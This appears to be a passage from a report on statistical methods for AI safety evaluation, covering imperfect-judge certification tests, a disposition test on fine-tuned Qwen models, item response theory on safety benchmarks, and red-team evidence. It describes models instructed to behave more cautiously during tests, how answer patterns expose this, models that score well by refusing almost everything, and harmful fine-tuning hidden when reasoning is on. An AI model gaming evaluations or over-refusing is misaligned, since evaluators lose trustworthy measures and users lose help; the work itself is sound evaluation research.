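Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test that allows for an imperfect judge. Its purpose is to certify that a model's true failure rate is below a tolerance t. People label a small set of answers, which the judge also labels, to estimate TPR and FPR. The judge alone then labels a much larger set. The formula above converts t into a judged rate t′, and the model passes if its judged rate is below

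t′ − 1.645 × √(t′(1 − t′)/n + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀)

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge labeled, n₁ is the number of failures in the human-labeled set, and n₀ is the number of acceptable answers in that set. The first term under the root is ordinary sampling noise. The other two account for uncertainty about the judge, and having the judge alone label more answers does not reduce them.

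The researchers tested the method in simulations and on data about toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies. It kept the rate of false certificates near the intended 5%. With a good judge, it also certified acceptable models more often than a test based on the human labels alone. A version that knew the judge's true error rates did better still, and the gap shows how much precision is lost by estimating those rates. Prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the new test, but it does not directly show which kind of judge error causes trouble.

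The main simulation used a tolerance of 25%, and the method is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, people label 1,000 answers, ten of which are failures, and the judge with the error rates above labels another 10,000. To pass, a model would need the judge to label fewer than about 2.1% of its answers as failures. Even a model that never failed would average 2.0% because of false alarms.

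Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. With a tolerance of 25% and a true failure rate of 15%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers meets it. With a tolerance of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures meets it only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.2% of acceptable answers. When a judge doesn't meet the condition, the human labels are better on their own. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

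Prior knowledge about the judge can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of labels in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate of the failure rate. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether the constraints are right.

### A safety tie that disappears

Kaplan built his test to detect changes in a model's disposition, its stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. To calibrate the test, he first put every question to the same model twice. On questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

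He then trained copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all so that the strength of each change was known. The self-interest test measured whether each copy would decline resources or access it did not need. An AI classifier labeled the replies, and Kaplan compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers. He tested the model with its reasoning before answering turned on and off.

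| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the copy trained on correct ones. The 90% interval for the difference was within 3 points of zero, so the test was large enough to show that they were close. With reasoning off, the same copy was 30 points worse. The near-equality Kaplan measured held only with reasoning on, so an operator who turned reasoning off to save money would get a very different model.

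The test could detect changes of about 3 points with reasoning on and about 6.5 to 11 points for the noisier models. Reasoning pushed nearly all the answers towards the safe end of the scale, which reduced both the noise and the effect the test was meant to measure, so the 3-point figure does not mean that reasoning makes the test more sensitive to bad training. Another part of the test, which used 35 harmful requests, could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

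Two further cautions apply to the small intervals. Results for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and the intervals for the reasoning-on comparisons do not include this variation. Kaplan had not fixed his equivalence margins before measuring, so his ranges show which differences the results rule out but do not establish equivalence. Neither caution is a reason to doubt the 30-point change.

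### Item response theory on safety benchmarks

Item response theory might separate models that all score close to 100%. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a two-parameter item response model to each of their six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 language models per benchmark. On Anthropic Red Team, the language models that scored above 95% had estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. Models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units of estimated ability.

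Converting scores to an ability scale helps less than it seems to. On 1,000 prompts, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures and one failure, so the raw counts already separate the models clearly. The ability scale widens the gaps between scores near the top of the range without adding data. Models that score 99.8% and 99.9% have two failures and one failure, which is too little data for any statistical model to rank them reliably.

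The stronger argument for item response theory is that it can reduce the number of items needed to rank models. The researchers let an adaptive test choose items for ten models left out of the fit, then compared its ranking with the ranking from the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items gave an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.73 for six random items. With 38 items, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.93. On HarmBench, random items did as well from the start. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, about 556 random items reached a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive test had not reached it after 3,000.

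In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Three factors explained 77% of the variance in the models' abilities: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single factor explained only 47%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. So a model's overall average can rise because it has started to refuse almost everything.

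Adaptive selection again helped most on very short tests. For three benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The researchers also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor, with typical errors of about 4 to 7 points. These tests are precise enough to detect a large change between training checkpoints, but not to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 0.5%.

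Their results also show that two equally rated models can answer many items differently. In 41 pairs, a 40-item test did not distinguish the two models' abilities on any benchmark, yet the models disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across the full set. For safety, it matters which items these are, because a model that stops giving insults and starts giving weapons advice may keep the same score.

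Access to each answer can also help detect a model that behaves more cautiously during a test. The researchers told some models to do this, either on every item or only on some. When the caution was selective, an unusual pattern of passes and failures revealed it in at least 80% of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The pattern check missed most cases in which the model was cautious throughout, but a comparison with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of them. These models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

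### Harder items, more replies and finer scores

Evaluators can reduce the number of ties, but every method of doing so changes what the result means.

Harder items produce more failures. The evaluator might disguise the requests or let a skilled attacker adapt to the model's replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It could take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence on whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A campaign also counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred messages, because each message depends on the earlier replies. The result measures resistance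 to that attack, not the failure rate in ordinary use.

Sampling a model repeatedly on the same prompt reveals failures that a single reply would miss. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 replies on 92.5% of prompts, and using three replies raised agreement to 95%. But a majority vote can hide rare failures, because a prompt that produces one dangerous reply in 20 would count as safe. Better measures are the share of harmful replies or the chance of at least one in a stated number of attempts. If two models fail a prompt 0.1% and 1% of the time, they nearly always tie on one attempt, but over 100 attempts their chances of at least one failure are about 10% and 63%.

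That second measure suits a persistent attacker, who needs only one success, but it exaggerates the risk for a user who asks once. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes a related measure, the number of replies before the first unsafe one, and estimates it from the prompt. Direct sampling is impractical when unsafe replies are very rare. If one reply in a million is unsafe, a sample of ten has a one-in-100,000 chance of including an unsafe reply.

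**Graded scores** can separate a mildly bad answer from a disastrous one. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that they lost this information by converting severity ratings to passes and failures. But grading cannot help when nearly all answers get the top grade. Kaplan had a second judge rate replies from 1 to 7, and 97% of those from the copy trained on correct advice scored 7. With reasoning on, the judge missed the hidden change in the 75% copy, as the classifier had. In an average grade, many slightly better answers can also outweigh one catastrophic answer, so evaluators should report severe failures separately.

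**Adaptive selection** favors items on which models disagree, and such items may be unusual in practice. Suppose borderline requests make up 1% of the harmful requests that users send. Model A fails 10% of the borderline requests and 0.5% of the plain ones, while Model B fails 20% and 0.1%. A test of only borderline items would put A ahead by 10 points, but in use A would fail about 0.6% of harmful requests and B about 0.3%.

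Nobody knows the right proportions for most deployments. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, by two measures of text similarity. A failure rate on these benchmarks is therefore not a failure rate for ordinary traffic. Since most real queries are not attacks, the comparison does not show that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers.

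An evaluator with a sample of real requests can still test more of the informative ones by drawing borderline requests at a higher, known rate. The failure rate for each type of request is then weighted by how common that type is. In the example, weights of 1% for borderline requests and 99% for plain ones would restore the correct order of A and B. The plain requests would still need a large sample, because nearly all of B's advantage comes from failures that occur once in 200 or once in 1,000 requests.
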